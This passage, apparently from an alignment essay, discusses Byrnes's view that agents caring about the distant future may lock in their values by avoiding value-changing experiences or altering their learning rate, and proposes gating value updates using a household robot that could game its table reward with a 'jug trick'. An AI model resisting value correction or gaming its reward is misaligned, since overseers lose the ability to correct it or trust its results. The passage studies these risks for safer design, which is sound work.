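An agent might also stop its own values from changing. It could avoid experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes, or alter its learning rate. Byrnes expects this by default from agents that care about the distant future, just as a person working to prevent nuclear war would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. He doesn't consider it inevitable, because people often welcome changes in their values as they grow older. This helps the designer if the protected values are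 good, but makes bad values impossible to correct.

Byrnes prefers to pause value updates only in certain situations, as in his theory of compassion, where the brain's predictor for other people learns only while someone is present. The table robot could update its values for driving and charging after every run, because the gauge and the force sensors are reliable. For the table reward, it could learn only from runs where the number of plates in the dishwasher confirms the classifier's output. It would then learn nothing from the jug trick, because one plate would be missing from the dishwasher. However, the robot would learn more slowly, and in a home without a dishwasher it would need another check to learn from the table reward at all.
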